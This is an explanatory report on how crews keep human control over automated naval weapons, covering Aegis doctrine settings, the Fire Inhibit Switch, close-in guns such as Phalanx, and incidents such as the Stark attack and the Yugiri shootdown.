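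The accounts disagree about the extra connections. According to the agency, a senior petty officer told subordinates to connect all four missiles, while the Taipei Times (2016) quoted an admiral as saying that the man who fired the missile had accidentally connected two too many. A former commander of the same type of corvette blamed the handling of the launch key. The ministry replied that the missile had no launch key (Taipei Times, *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies*, 2016).

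The simulation device worked on one missile, but the accident happened because another missile didn't have one. The Mk 41's exercise check should catch such a mismatch because it covers every canister. But it applies only after someone has put the launcher in the exercise state, and the corvette's crew had two of its missiles in combat mode. Several manual interlocks can also fail together if their operators all misunderstand the same drill, as they did aboard the American carrier Saratoga in 1992.

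### One step farther back

Schneider was uneasy about the automation he was promoting. He called the removal of people from the loop an "insidious penalty" and wrote that the threat had forced the Navy to move the operator "one step farther back from being in a position to step in". Sailors used to be present when unexpected things happened, and he asked how much the Navy had come to depend on that.

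The designers required human action while the ship is raising its readiness and allowed fully automatic operation once it is in ready alert. A person enables the canisters, and a person turns the launch-enable key. Both may happen long before a target appears, and the same permission then covers every launch until somebody withdraws it. Whether anyone approves each shot depends on how the crew has set the weapons control system. If that setting allows firing without approval, the launcher can't supply the missing check.

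The launcher's own controls also provide no quick way to stop just one missile. Someone has to go to the canister switch to hold back a single missile. The launch-enable key works immediately from the CIC, but it stops every missile in the launcher, including any the ship may need right then to defend itself. A TAO who doubts one launch among several therefore has a strong reason not to use the key.

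It is hard to say how well the barriers have worked. Schneider cites more than 100 major safety analyses, over 50 test flights and unqualified approval from a panel of senior officers, which shows a great deal of effort but not what the analysts found. The U.S. Navy reports a launch success rate of about 99%, so roughly 40 attempts have failed, but that rate covers only missiles that crews wanted to fire. Judging the interlocks would require knowing how often they stopped a missile that should not have launched.

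### Recent testing, and what the Navy keeps private

The Navy still uses the equipment behind the second cardinal rule. *Warfare Center Develops New Tool to Help Sailors Keep Vertical Launching System* (McMahon, 2026) mentions missile simulator carts and test stands for launch sequencers among the Navy's current tools, and puts the number of US ships with the launcher at about 80. A launch depends on the cell hatches opening as well as on the digital checks, and most of the article concerns the rods that latch those hatches. Sailors must work the rods back and forth every other month so they don't seize, and some have been using screwdrivers and pry bars, which damage the rim of the cell.

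Another Navy team tests whether crews can handle new weapons aboard a particular ship. NAVAIR's *SWIT prevents costly mistakes before weapons reach the fleet*, from February 2026, describes how the team carries inert weapons along the actual routes through the ship, because drawings miss things. One crew could no longer get weapons down an aisle after somebody installed a vending machine. The team is sensibly independent of both the weapon's programme and the installers, but it covers storage, movement and handling and doesn't certify firing circuits.

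The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, evaluates the computers that send the launcher its orders. Its report for the 2025 fiscal year, *Aegis Modernization Program*, found continuing problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis displays and the older SPY-1 radar. DOT&E judged one recent version of Aegis unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability, and had too little data to judge the newest. These findings don't mean that a launcher interlock is faulty, but the person deciding whether to withdraw launch enable relies on the Aegis displays, and an unstable display makes that decision harder.

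The office's assessment of how effectively that recent version fights is classified. Its public report lists the vertical launcher as part of Aegis, but neither that report nor the Navy's fact sheet describes the launcher's interlocks. The most detailed public accounts are therefore Schneider's paper and a training manual that seems to be the U.S. Navy's *Gunner's Mate 3 & 2* (1996). They don't establish whether today's launchers keep the same relays, message checks and minimum of three interlocks. The safety of anyone working inside the launcher could depend on which key prevails when the one in the CIC is on and the one at the launcher is off, but neither source covers this.

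## How do crews control a ship that can fire missiles automatically?

On an Aegis ship, either a sailor pressing a button or the computers alone can send orders to the vertical launcher, depending on how the crew has set the system. Paul Scharre describes these settings in *Army of None* (2018), drawing on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. He had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons.

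### The four settings

A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons, and the crew can choose how much of each engagement it handles.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the tracks | Engage the track directly, from firing solution to launch |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
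| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Engages and fires on any track that meets its conditions | Nothing more, but can step in to stop it |

In every setting except Auto-Special, the ship fires only if the crew acts. This includes Auto SM, although its name confusingly suggests that it is automatic.

### Rules for different threats

A ship's crew can apply different settings to different threats at the same time by using doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes these as if-then rules that an operator enters at a console. The conditions can include a track's position, height, course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. They can also include its response to IFF (identification friend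 or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

An invented statement might read, "IF the track is airborne AND inbound AND faster than a set speed AND below a set height AND has given no friendly reply, THEN engage it under Auto-Special." Another statement could apply Auto SM to aircraft, which usually give the crew more warning than cruise missiles.

Doctrine statements govern firing, but operators also use them to manage the radar and weapons control programs, according to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text. Montgomery adds that the statements set which sectors the radar concentrates on, so a poor choice of sector could delay a shot even if the firing rule is sound.

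### Who writes, tests and activates the rules

Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the ship's likely missions, the intelligence and the region. It recommends doctrine statements to the captain, who approves them. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre when Scharre visited, said that crews can activate statements one at a time or in packages. Some packages are for situations when people have time to weigh each threat. Others are for saturation attacks, which are too large for the watch team to handle, and a single button can activate all the statements in the package. Galluch said the team had ten or twelve people, who might also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats.

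Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though the captain can delegate this to the TAO in written orders. Galluch said he never sailed with weapons doctrine active unless he expected a fight. He was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none active, as long as the doctrine statements were tested and ready, because a crew can then activate them in seconds.

When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew activates the statements with the weapons disabled and watches whether ordinary traffic would set them off. This can expose a rule that would make the ship fire at a harmless aircraft, but it can't show how the rule would perform in a real attack.

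The test also can't rule out rare errors. Even if the doctrine would have fired at none of 3,000 harmless tracks, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes wartime traffic resembles peacetime traffic, and Scharre himself warns that it won't.

### The Fire Inhibit Switch

The crew can test doctrine safely because of the Fire Inhibit Switch (FIS), a keyed cutout in the ship's hardware.

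| Key | Light | Firing voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | Cannot reach the weapons |
| Inserted | Red | Cannot reach the weapons |
| Turned to the right | Green | Can reach the weapons |

Scharre says the switch controls all the ship's weapons, but Montgomery mentions only the vertical launchers, so it is unclear whether a red key also stops the guns.

In the manual setting, somebody still has to press the firing button after the key is turned to green. If a track already meets the conditions of an active Auto-Special statement, turning the key is the last human action before the missile launches.

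Once the FIS is green, it stays green until somebody turns it back, so it is not a dead-man control. The latching key in the earlier table of faults works the same way.

### Where the firing devices are kept

The crew can also take firing devices out altogether, and the US Navy has graded its ships' readiness partly by where those devices are. Its "weapon postures" appear in a set of training slides that cite a tactical note numbered "94", so they probably date from the 1990s and current rules may differ. *Weapon Posture 3*, *Weapon Posture 2* and *Weapon Posture 1* give these definitions:

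| Posture | Firing devices | Readiness | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Removed, in the captain's custody | Ammunition locked up; may need several hours to reach posture 2 or 1 | Home port and nearby US waters |
| 2 | Not installed, in the custody of authorised people | Ammunition in ready-service magazines; may need several minutes to change posture | Routine steaming on deployment |
| 1 | Installed | Few actions needed to fire | Exercise firings, or when commanders direct it |

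Only posture 1 leaves the firing devices installed. Even then, an operator must take a further step before the ship can shoot. *Ship Systems Configuration* adds a state of heightened readiness, called "tactical", above the three postures. The FIS key seems to be the sort of firing device the slides refer to, though they don't name it. If so, an Aegis ship on routine deployment would have had no key in the switch.

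After the accident aboard the carrier Saratoga, the Navy introduced the postures, originally called "Fire Breaks", to prevent accidental firings and to let a commander put a whole group of ships into a known state. *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose* records more than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents in the fleet since then, but without a figure for earlier years it is hard to say whether the postures helped.

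Different weapons on one ship could be in different postures. *Battle Group Operations* lists air and surface warfare at posture 1 and undersea warfare at posture 2 for the 5th Fleet, which covers the Middle East. The posture system was mainly for peacetime, though. According to *Weapon System Postures*, ships are expected to leave the postures when the alert level rises, which is when a captain is most likely to want automatic firing.

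### A demonstration in the simulator

Galluch's staff showed Scharre each setting on a simulator with the same terminals as a real ship. They began in manual mode with one simulated track, and Galluch played the captain. Three sailors built a firing solution, reporting each step, and Galluch ordered the TAO to turn the FIS key to green. He then gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The process took well under a minute, and the TAO turned the key back to red as soon as the missile launched.

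In Semi-Auto, the computer produced part of the solution and cut the time by more than half. In Auto SM, the crew followed the same routine and again turned the key to green before firing.

For Auto-Special, the crew activated the doctrine while the key was still red. When a track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green. Within a few heartbeats, by Scharre's count, a sailor announced that the missiles had launched, and the TAO immediately turned the key back to red.

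Staff of a training centre staged these demonstrations. They faced one track at a time, knew it was coming and didn't have to work out whether it was an airliner. The times also aren't quite comparable. The manual time includes building the firing solution, while the time given in heartbeats starts when the key turned green, and by then the computer may already have done much of its work.

In a final Auto-Special run, Galluch ordered the crew to abort after launch. Someone pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight. Turning back the launch-enable key can stop a missile only until its rocket motor ignites, so the abort gives the crew a veto for some time after that.

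The time available to abort depends on how far the missile has to fly. If the missile averages 1 kilometre a second and its target is closing at 300 metres a second, they meet after about 15 seconds when the target starts 20 kilometres away, which leaves the crew a little time to reconsider. At 5 kilometres they meet in under 4 seconds, and the abort in the simulator took almost that long to work.

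### Whose decision is it?

Scharre saw a crew that didn't trust the automation and kept a hand on the key, though he had expected the sailors to sit back and let the computer work. He argues that doctrine reflects the captain's intent, because the captain decides in advance how to treat certain threats, while the key gives the crew tight control over when the weapons can fire. He contrasts this with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, whose crews had a few operating modes and relied on rules that other people had written years earlier.

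Other writers also count decisions made before an engagement as a form of control. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way to make people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. A doctrine statement that a captain has read, tested and approved is similar to such a directive.

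But a doctrine statement reflects the captain's intent only as well as its conditions describe it. The captain wants to shoot down missiles, while the statement specifies speed, height, course and IFF replies. Those conditions closely match a fast missile coming from a hostile coast, but drones are harder to tell apart from aircraft. Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, quotes a serving officer saying that the drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer commander told him that when a drone and a friendly jet are at the same bearing and range, the crew or the radar can swap their tracks. Even a sound rule would then be applied to data about the wrong object.

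The crew also has to understand how its doctrine statements combine. Montgomery reports that operators didn't trust Aegis to run with a human only supervising, partly because they didn't understand how the statements interact. She refers to interviews with several operators but cites only one for this point, so the evidence is thin, though that interview was with a former air defence instructor at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, who should have known the subject well. Galluch told Scharre that crews check how the statements overlap before relying on them. If that check is poor, a captain could approve ten sensible statements without foreseeing their combined effect.

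Scharre and Montgomery also describe the human role differently. Scharre places the crew on the loop in Auto-Special, while Montgomery argues that Navy practice and the FIS put a person back in the loop. Both can be right, depending on when the crew turns the key. In the simulator, the track appeared first, so the officer who turned the key was permitting that engagement. If the key is already green when a track appears, the crew is only on the loop.

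### When the key has to stay green

Auto-Special is mainly for saturation attacks, when the tactical action officer (TAO) can't turn the key back to red after each shot. Red disables every weapon the switch controls, so doing that would delay the next launch. The key has to stay green, so a single turn enables every launch during the attack.

Even so, the key limits how long the doctrine can fire, which reduces wrong shots even if nobody spots a mistake as it happens. Take the error rate of 1 in 1,000 from the example above, and suppose that 200 harmless tracks pass the ship each day. If Auto-Special is active and the key is green for 30 days, 6,000 harmless tracks will pass and the ship will wrongly fire at about six. If the key is green for only 20 minutes, about three will pass, and the expected number of wrong shots falls to about 0.003. These numbers are invented, and they assume that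 traffic is no harder to sort during an attack than at other times, which is optimistic if a carrier's own jets are returning to the ship.

The key is much less useful for sparing a single target. Turning it to red would prevent that launch but, like withdrawing launch enable, would also stop every other missile. To spare only one target, somebody has to notice the doubtful track among all the others and then stop that engagement or abort the missile.

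Scharre's claim therefore fits the careful single shots he watched better than it fits a mass attack. In a mass attack, the green key reflects a human judgement that the ship needs automatic defence, but the doctrine determines each target unless somebody intervenes.

Montgomery worries more about a key left on red. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer Nitze in the South China Sea, in which the crew has disabled the launchers for a peacetime mission and supersonic missiles hit the ship before its defences can stop them. She concludes that the Navy should stop using people as the safeguard for a system they don't trust, and instead make the system trustworthy enough to act in time. Her story illustrates the danger of disabling launchers as a precaution, but we can't use a fictional example to estimate how often a real crew would face that choice.

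### Aegis in recent fighting

Recent public accounts say how many targets ships destroyed but little about the settings crews used. Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026) reports that the destroyer Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment that ended in November 2026, but it doesn't mention the Aegis setting. A crew working manually could handle sixteen targets in a year if they came one at a time, but several may have arrived together.

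In *The shield of the fleet*, an official Navy article, Watermolen (2025) describes operators selecting a weapon while Aegis calculates the timing and the point of interception. This suggests a human in the loop, although the article describes the system in general rather than its use in a battle.

Reports from the Red Sea also describe people deciding when to fire. Ziezulewicz describes sailors approving firing orders and tactical action officers doing a "hook and look", which means selecting an unknown track and working to identify it. The captain of the cruiser Gettysburg decided to fire when his ship shot down an American jet in December 2024, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

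Crews may have relied more on automation against anti-ship ballistic missiles. The captain of the destroyer Carney told reporters that these missiles were so fast that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the ship's systems, according to Task & Purpose. His crew had only seconds to respond, which would be a reason to use Auto-Special, but he didn't say in those remarks whether they used it.

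The software that the doctrine relies on is also changing faster. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who heads the Navy's programme office for integrated warfare systems, said in April 2026 that combat in the Red Sea and against Iran had helped the Navy get improvements to deployed ships more quickly (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps filter noise from radar data. Better software should give the crew better tracks, but it could also change which tracks meet the conditions of a doctrine statement. A captain who receives an update during a deployment therefore has good reason to turn the key to red and test the doctrine again.

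## How do crews control guns and short-range missiles that fire by themselves?

The most widespread close-in weapon system (CIWS) is the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun. The Dutch Goalkeeper is larger, with seven 30 mm barrels. Once the crew switches it to automatic, either gun can carry out a whole engagement by itself.

Phalanx needs very little help from the rest of the ship to do this. According to Kunstmann, its designers meant it to work on its own, and the US Navy deployed it before Aegis was fully operational. The gun can therefore keep defending a ship whose main combat system has failed. It can also fire at an object that nobody in the CIC has identified, and on an Aegis ship a red Fire Inhibit Switch may not stop it.

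### From search to burst

Phalanx has two antennas. The search antenna measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and height of nearby objects, and the gun's computer applies a few tests to each one:

- Is it getting closer to the ship?
- Is it heading for the ship, or could it still turn and hit it?
- Is its speed between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits?

If an object passes, the gun swings towards it. At about 8 km, a second antenna with a much narrower, more precise view takes over. The gun fires at about 2 km, when the computer calculates that the chance of a hit is greatest.

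These tests all concern movement, and Phalanx doesn't use IFF, so a friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship can pass them. Goalkeeper does use IFF to rule out friendly aircraft. Its search radar sweeps the horizon once a second and can follow up to 18 objects, which the computer ranks by threat so that the gun fires at the most urgent first. Its tracking radar uses two frequency bands, which helps to distinguish a low missile from radar reflections off the waves, and the operator can also follow the target with a camera. Goalkeeper reportedly destroys a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it.

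Phalanx and Goalkeeper both first aim at where the target should be when the rounds arrive. Phalanx then tracks both the target and its own rounds, measures the angle between them and shifts its aim by that amount. A burst that passes 3 metres wide at 1,500 metres is off by about a tenth of a degree. The computer can correct this without working out whether the cause was wind, a worn barrel or a badly aligned mounting. Goalkeeper's tracking radar also monitors the line of fire and makes small corrections.

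This method depends on a continuous stream of rounds, which limits what a hold-fire control can do. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives Phalanx's top rate as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. The rounds leave the barrels at about 1,100 metres a second, so they take almost 1.4 seconds to cover 1,500 metres, even ignoring drag. About 100 rounds are therefore already in the air when somebody stops the gun.

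### What the crew can set

Public sources describe the gun's modes better than its switches. Phalanx has at least these three:

| Setting | What the gun does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-by | Does not engage | Change the mode before the gun can fire |
| Manual | Tracks the target and recommends firing | Approve the engagement |
| Automatic | Fires when an object passes its tests | Nothing more |

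The first two names come from the investigation into the 1987 attack on the frigate Stark, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act. The investigators called the second mode "AAW Manual", for anti-air warfare, but didn't explain what the operator does in it. The table's account of the operator's role therefore comes from general descriptions of the gun, in which the computer can either fire or recommend firing to an operator.

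In manual mode, the operator effectively has a firing key, while in automatic mode the crew has at most a veto. The limits on target speed are a third kind of control, closer to an Aegis doctrine statement. Raising the minimum speed protects slow aircraft but also prevents the gun from engaging slow drones.

It is harder to establish how a crew stops the gun. Kunstmann names no crew controls, and neither does the Royal Navy (2023) in its announcement of a maintenance and upgrade contract for Phalanx. The parts of the Stark investigation report that the US Navy released name modes but no hold-fire switch. A gun that can fire by itself almost certainly has such a switch, and returning the gun to stand-by should also stop it. But these sources don't state whether the switch would still work after a wire broke, or how quickly it acts. General descriptions of Goalkeeper mention human oversight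 and an operator's panel, but don't identify the controls that enable and prevent automatic fire.

(The Royal Navy calls Phalanx its penultimate line of defence, because the last is a team of sailors with machine guns. Britain's policy on human control of Phalanx comes up later, with those of other governments.)

### Sea Wolf and the sailor with the television

Some close-in weapons fire missiles instead of shells. SeaRAM combines Phalanx's sensors with a missile launcher. The Royal Navy first deployed an older missile system, Sea Wolf, in the frigate Broadsword in 1978. Edwards describes the system from a naval engineer's viewpoint in *Seawolf Sitrep*, a 1986 article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*.

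The designers intended Sea Wolf to be fully automatic. It would track an object, calculate its closing speed and how near it would pass, assign a launcher, and fire and guide two missiles. It was precise enough that crews tested it by tracking 4.5-inch shells fired towards the ship, and its missiles often destroyed a shell in practice firings.

It struggled with missiles that skim the sea. Radar waves from a low target reach the ship both directly and by reflecting off the water, so the tracker also receives an image of the target that appears to be below the surface. This effect, called multipath, is worse in calm water because a smooth surface reflects the waves more like a mirror.

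A narrower radar beam makes it easier to distinguish a low-flying missile from its image in the water. Sea Wolf's first tracker had a beam 2 to 3 degrees wide. At 2 km, a 2.5-degree beam is about 87 metres tall. A missile flying 5 metres above the water and its image, 10 metres below the missile, both fit easily inside, and the tracker can't cleanly separate them. A half-degree beam is only about 17 metres tall at that distance. Centred on the missile, it reaches less than 9 metres down, so the image falls just outside.

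Until the Navy had a narrower beam for low targets, a leading seaman in the operations room followed the incoming missile on television and kept a crosswire on it by hand. After launch, the system automatically guided the Sea Wolf missile to the crosswire. The method worked well in good visibility, and in November 1983 the frigate Brilliant used it to show that Sea Wolf could defeat an Exocet, a French anti-ship missile.

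The replacement tracker, the Type 911, added a second radar for low targets, based on one the British Army used with its Rapier missiles. This radar works at a higher frequency, which gives a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size. Edwards writes that with it Sea Wolf could finally have the "fully automatic" performance originally requested, by day or night and down to sea-skimming height.

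A chart of the older system would show a human in the loop, since the missile couldn't hit a low target without one. The sailor could presumably have spoiled a shot by steering the crosswire away, and so had a limited veto. But the Navy had put the sailor there to do a job the radar did badly. Edwards lists dependence on "the human factor" and on good visibility as limitations, and doesn't count the loss of the sailor's judgement as a drawback of the new tracker. He was writing about engineering and doesn't explain who authorised firing, so an officer may have given permission separately in both versions.

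### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocets at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx never fired. The U.S. Navy's investigators reconstructed the last few minutes in detail, and these events bear most on the gun:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves the CIC for the toilet without telling the TAO |
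| 21:04 | A colleague sends a sailor to fetch him |
| 21:05 | The fighter, about 32 nautical miles away, turns towards the ship, and nobody in the CIC notices |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches the first missile, and the TAO notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The fighter launches the second missile while the crew is radioing warnings to the pilot |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

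The Stark's Phalanx gun stayed in stand-by throughout the attack, and nobody switched it even to manual. A hold-fire control could not have helped, because the gun was already holding fire. The crew needed to give it permission to fire, and had about four minutes to do so between the fighter's turn and the first hit.

Even with permission to fire, Phalanx might not have worked. The ship held its course as the missiles came in from the port bow, instead of turning to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that this left Phalanx out of position to shoot. The gun also had a wrongly connected wire and had intermittently failed one of its tests. The captain knew about the failures, but his combat systems officer had told him that the gun worked in battle short, a mode that bypassed some safety cut-outs. The crew hadn't fired the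 gun since 22 March and was overdue for a monthly calibration firing, partly because sailors wrongly believed they could do this only in areas approved for gunnery.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, was more confident. He concluded that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have prevented even the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But he was judging the whole system, which also included anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun and decoy launchers, so his conclusion doesn't establish that Phalanx alone would have stopped the missiles.

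The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave reporters a different account three days after the attack. He said the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a third version, in which the crew put the gun into stand-by at about 21:08. The investigators' version deserves the most weight because they heard the witnesses and compared their testimony with radio recordings. Brindel also said he was in the command centre during the attack, but the investigators placed him in his cabin until the first missile hit.

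Brindel said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. That concern is worth taking seriously, because a captain setting the mode for a whole patrol has to consider every aircraft that might come close. Automatic would have put the Iraqi pilot at little risk that night, though, since his fighter was still about 10 nautical miles away, far beyond the gun's reach, when the Stark finally locked a radar on it.

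### Fire that went past the target

On 13 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship El Paso was firing its Phalanx gun at a target drone in an exercise off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, which began to fall into the sea. The gun then fired at it again as though it were still a threat. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the Iwo Jima, killing one officer and injuring a petty officer.

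The usual accounts of the accident don't specify which mode the weapon was in. It engaged the falling drone a second time, which suggests that it was in automatic mode, or at least that its permission to fire still applied after the first burst. A hold-fire control could have prevented the deaths and injuries only if somebody had used it between the first hit and the second burst, probably a matter of seconds. That person would have needed to watch the line of fire, because the drone was a legitimate target and the danger came from what lay beyond it.

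It would have been more reliable to keep the Iwo Jima out of that line before the exercise began. Firing cutouts normally stop a gun from firing in fixed directions, such as toward its own ship, so they can't follow a second ship moving nearby.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two missiles towards a group of allied ships. The battleship Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The frigate Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in an automatic target-acquisition mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, 2 to 3 nautical miles away, but injured nobody. A British destroyer dealt with the Iraqi attack using its own missiles.

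In this case the gun's mode is on record, and the incident shows why a veto is hard to use in practice. The Jarrett's crew had good reason to leave the gun free to fire by itself, since missiles were in the air. To stop the burst, someone would have had to recognise within a second or two that the gun was aimed at the wrong object, while wondering whether a missile was about to arrive.

### The destroyer Yugiri, 1996

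In June 1996, a US Navy A-6 attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The ship's Phalanx shot down the jet instead of the target. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

Japanese defence officials first suspected the gun, which they said was supposed to be programmed so that it couldn't shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, Japan's Defense Agency blamed human error. Its investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

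Neither report states which mode the gun was in. Since an officer gave an order to fire, a person probably either approved the engagement or switched the gun to automatic at that moment. In either case, the accident happened with a person's permission, a control that should have prevented it.

The best time to hold fire was before the order, and how long the crew needed to wait depends on how far the target was behind the jet, which is disputed. According to The War Zone, US officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second. With 2.5 miles of cable, the target would have reached any given point about 23 seconds after the jet, which is plenty of time for an officer to hold fire until the jet was clear. With 100 metres, it would have followed little more than half a second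 behind, which is too short a gap for anyone to time a firing key, and safety would have depended on the gun's ability to distinguish the target from the jet.

Once the gun began firing, a hold-fire control could have done little for the jet, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second and the engines quickly caught fire. The US Navy has since added infrared and video cameras to Phalanx that point in the same direction as the gun. They would help an operator recognise a plane before approving fire, but only if the procedure leaves time to look.

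### USS Gravely, 2024

Phalanx worked as intended on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer Gravely used it against a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. A senior defence official confirmed that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that this was the first use of Phalanx in that conflict.

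American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, officials told CNN, as quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. So this one had already passed several points at which it could have been stopped. The official who spoke to Military Times declined to explain why the ship had resorted to its gun, and another declined to discuss with The War Zone how the Gravely had shot the missile down. The US command did not say whether the Gravely was the intended target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*.

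These reports don't give the gun's mode either. But the missile was so close that the gun must already have been in automatic or had an operator ready to approve fire at once. On the Stark, the gun was in stand-by and the operator's seat was empty.

### Inhibited or free

Crews can keep a gun inhibited to protect helicopters and neighbouring ships, which has no drawback until a missile arrives. If they leave it free to fire, it is ready for the missile, but they accept a small risk of a wrong shot for every hour it stays that way. Some hypothetical numbers show how the balance between these risks can change.

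Suppose that on a quiet patrol, the chance of a missile getting close enough for the gun to matter is 1 in 10,000 per day. If the gun is inhibited and the crew enables it too late half the time, the ship faces a missile without its gun once in 20,000 days on average. Suppose also that a gun in automatic would fire at something friendly once in 5,000 days. On these figures, leaving the gun in automatic causes four wrong shootings for every attack in which only an automatic gun would have been ready.

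Now suppose the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 per day. The ship with the inhibited gun is caught out once in 200 days, 25 times as often as the free gun makes a mistake. (This counts incidents, not lives, and one missile in a frigate's sleeping quarters can kill far more people than a burst through a helicopter. On the other side, it assumes that the gun always hits the missile.)

So it makes sense to change the mode with the threat, roughly as Captain Galluch described doing with weapons doctrine on Aegis ships. But someone has to notice that the threat has changed. The Stark had received many warnings. Briefers had told its officers that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and a message three days before the attack predicted more Iraqi flights of the kind used to attack ships. That evening, another American ship repeatedly reported that the attacking fighter was flying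 a "ship attack profile". The TAO still expected it to pass harmlessly. The captain believed the ship was at "Condition III Yellow", while the watch team believed it was at a different state of readiness, "Condition III White".

In manual mode, the gun tracks the target and a person only has to approve firing. This saves some of the time lost in stand-by, but it requires an alert operator at the console for the whole watch, which the Stark lacked. Human approval also doesn't always prevent mistakes, since a person probably gave permission to fire when Yugiri's crew made its mistake.

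The best argument for letting a close-in gun fire by itself is its short reach. An Aegis missile can hit an aircraft many miles away, but an aircraft normally has to come within a couple of kilometres, on a course that threatens the ship, to set off Phalanx. Airliners at cruising height don't do that, but the ship's own helicopters and low-flying military jets might. The rounds also carry beyond the range at which the gun is meant to hit its targets, which is how some struck the Missouri. Leaving Phalanx in automatic is therefore less risky for a ship sailing alone than for one in a formation, where friendly aircraft come and go and stray rounds could hit other ships.

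## Can a person use a veto in time, and will they?

The time a crew has to approve or stop a shot depends mostly on how far away the radar first detects the target and how fast the target is coming. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A common rule of thumb, which allows for the air bending the waves slightly, is:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

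A radar 15 m above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km away. If the ship's gun opens fire at 1.5 km, a missile flying at 300 m/s, a little slower than sound, takes about 79 seconds to get from the horizon to the gun's range. One flying at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes 28 seconds.

### A time budget

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding whether to fire. The budget below illustrates this with invented times for each step, assuming that everyone is awake and at their console.

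| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to gun range | 79 s | 28 s |
| Radar forms a reliable track | −6 s | −6 s |
| Crew identifies the track | −15 s | −15 s |
| Operator reports, officer answers | −6 s | −6 s |
| Operator reacts and works the control | −2 s | −2 s |
| Time to spare | 50 s | −1 s |

The crew have most of a minute left to think if the missile is the slower one, but with the faster one they are a second late even if they take no time to think.

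Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon. If reflections from the sea delay detection until 15 km, the crew has 16 seconds to spare against the slower missile and is 13 seconds late against the faster one. A taller mast doesn't help much, since doubling the radar's height to 30 m gains only about 8 seconds against the faster missile.

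Once the gun opens fire, the missile covers the last 1.5 km in 5 seconds, or in under 2 seconds at the higher speed. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if an officer takes a second to say "Check fire" and the operator takes another to react, it fires 150 rounds after the officer has decided to stop it.

The veto is for stopping fire at something the system has mistaken for a missile, such as a friendly jet, and a jet often allows more time than a real missile would. A jet flying at 250 m/s at a height of 100 m comes over the horizon about 57 km away and takes nearly four minutes to reach the gun's range.

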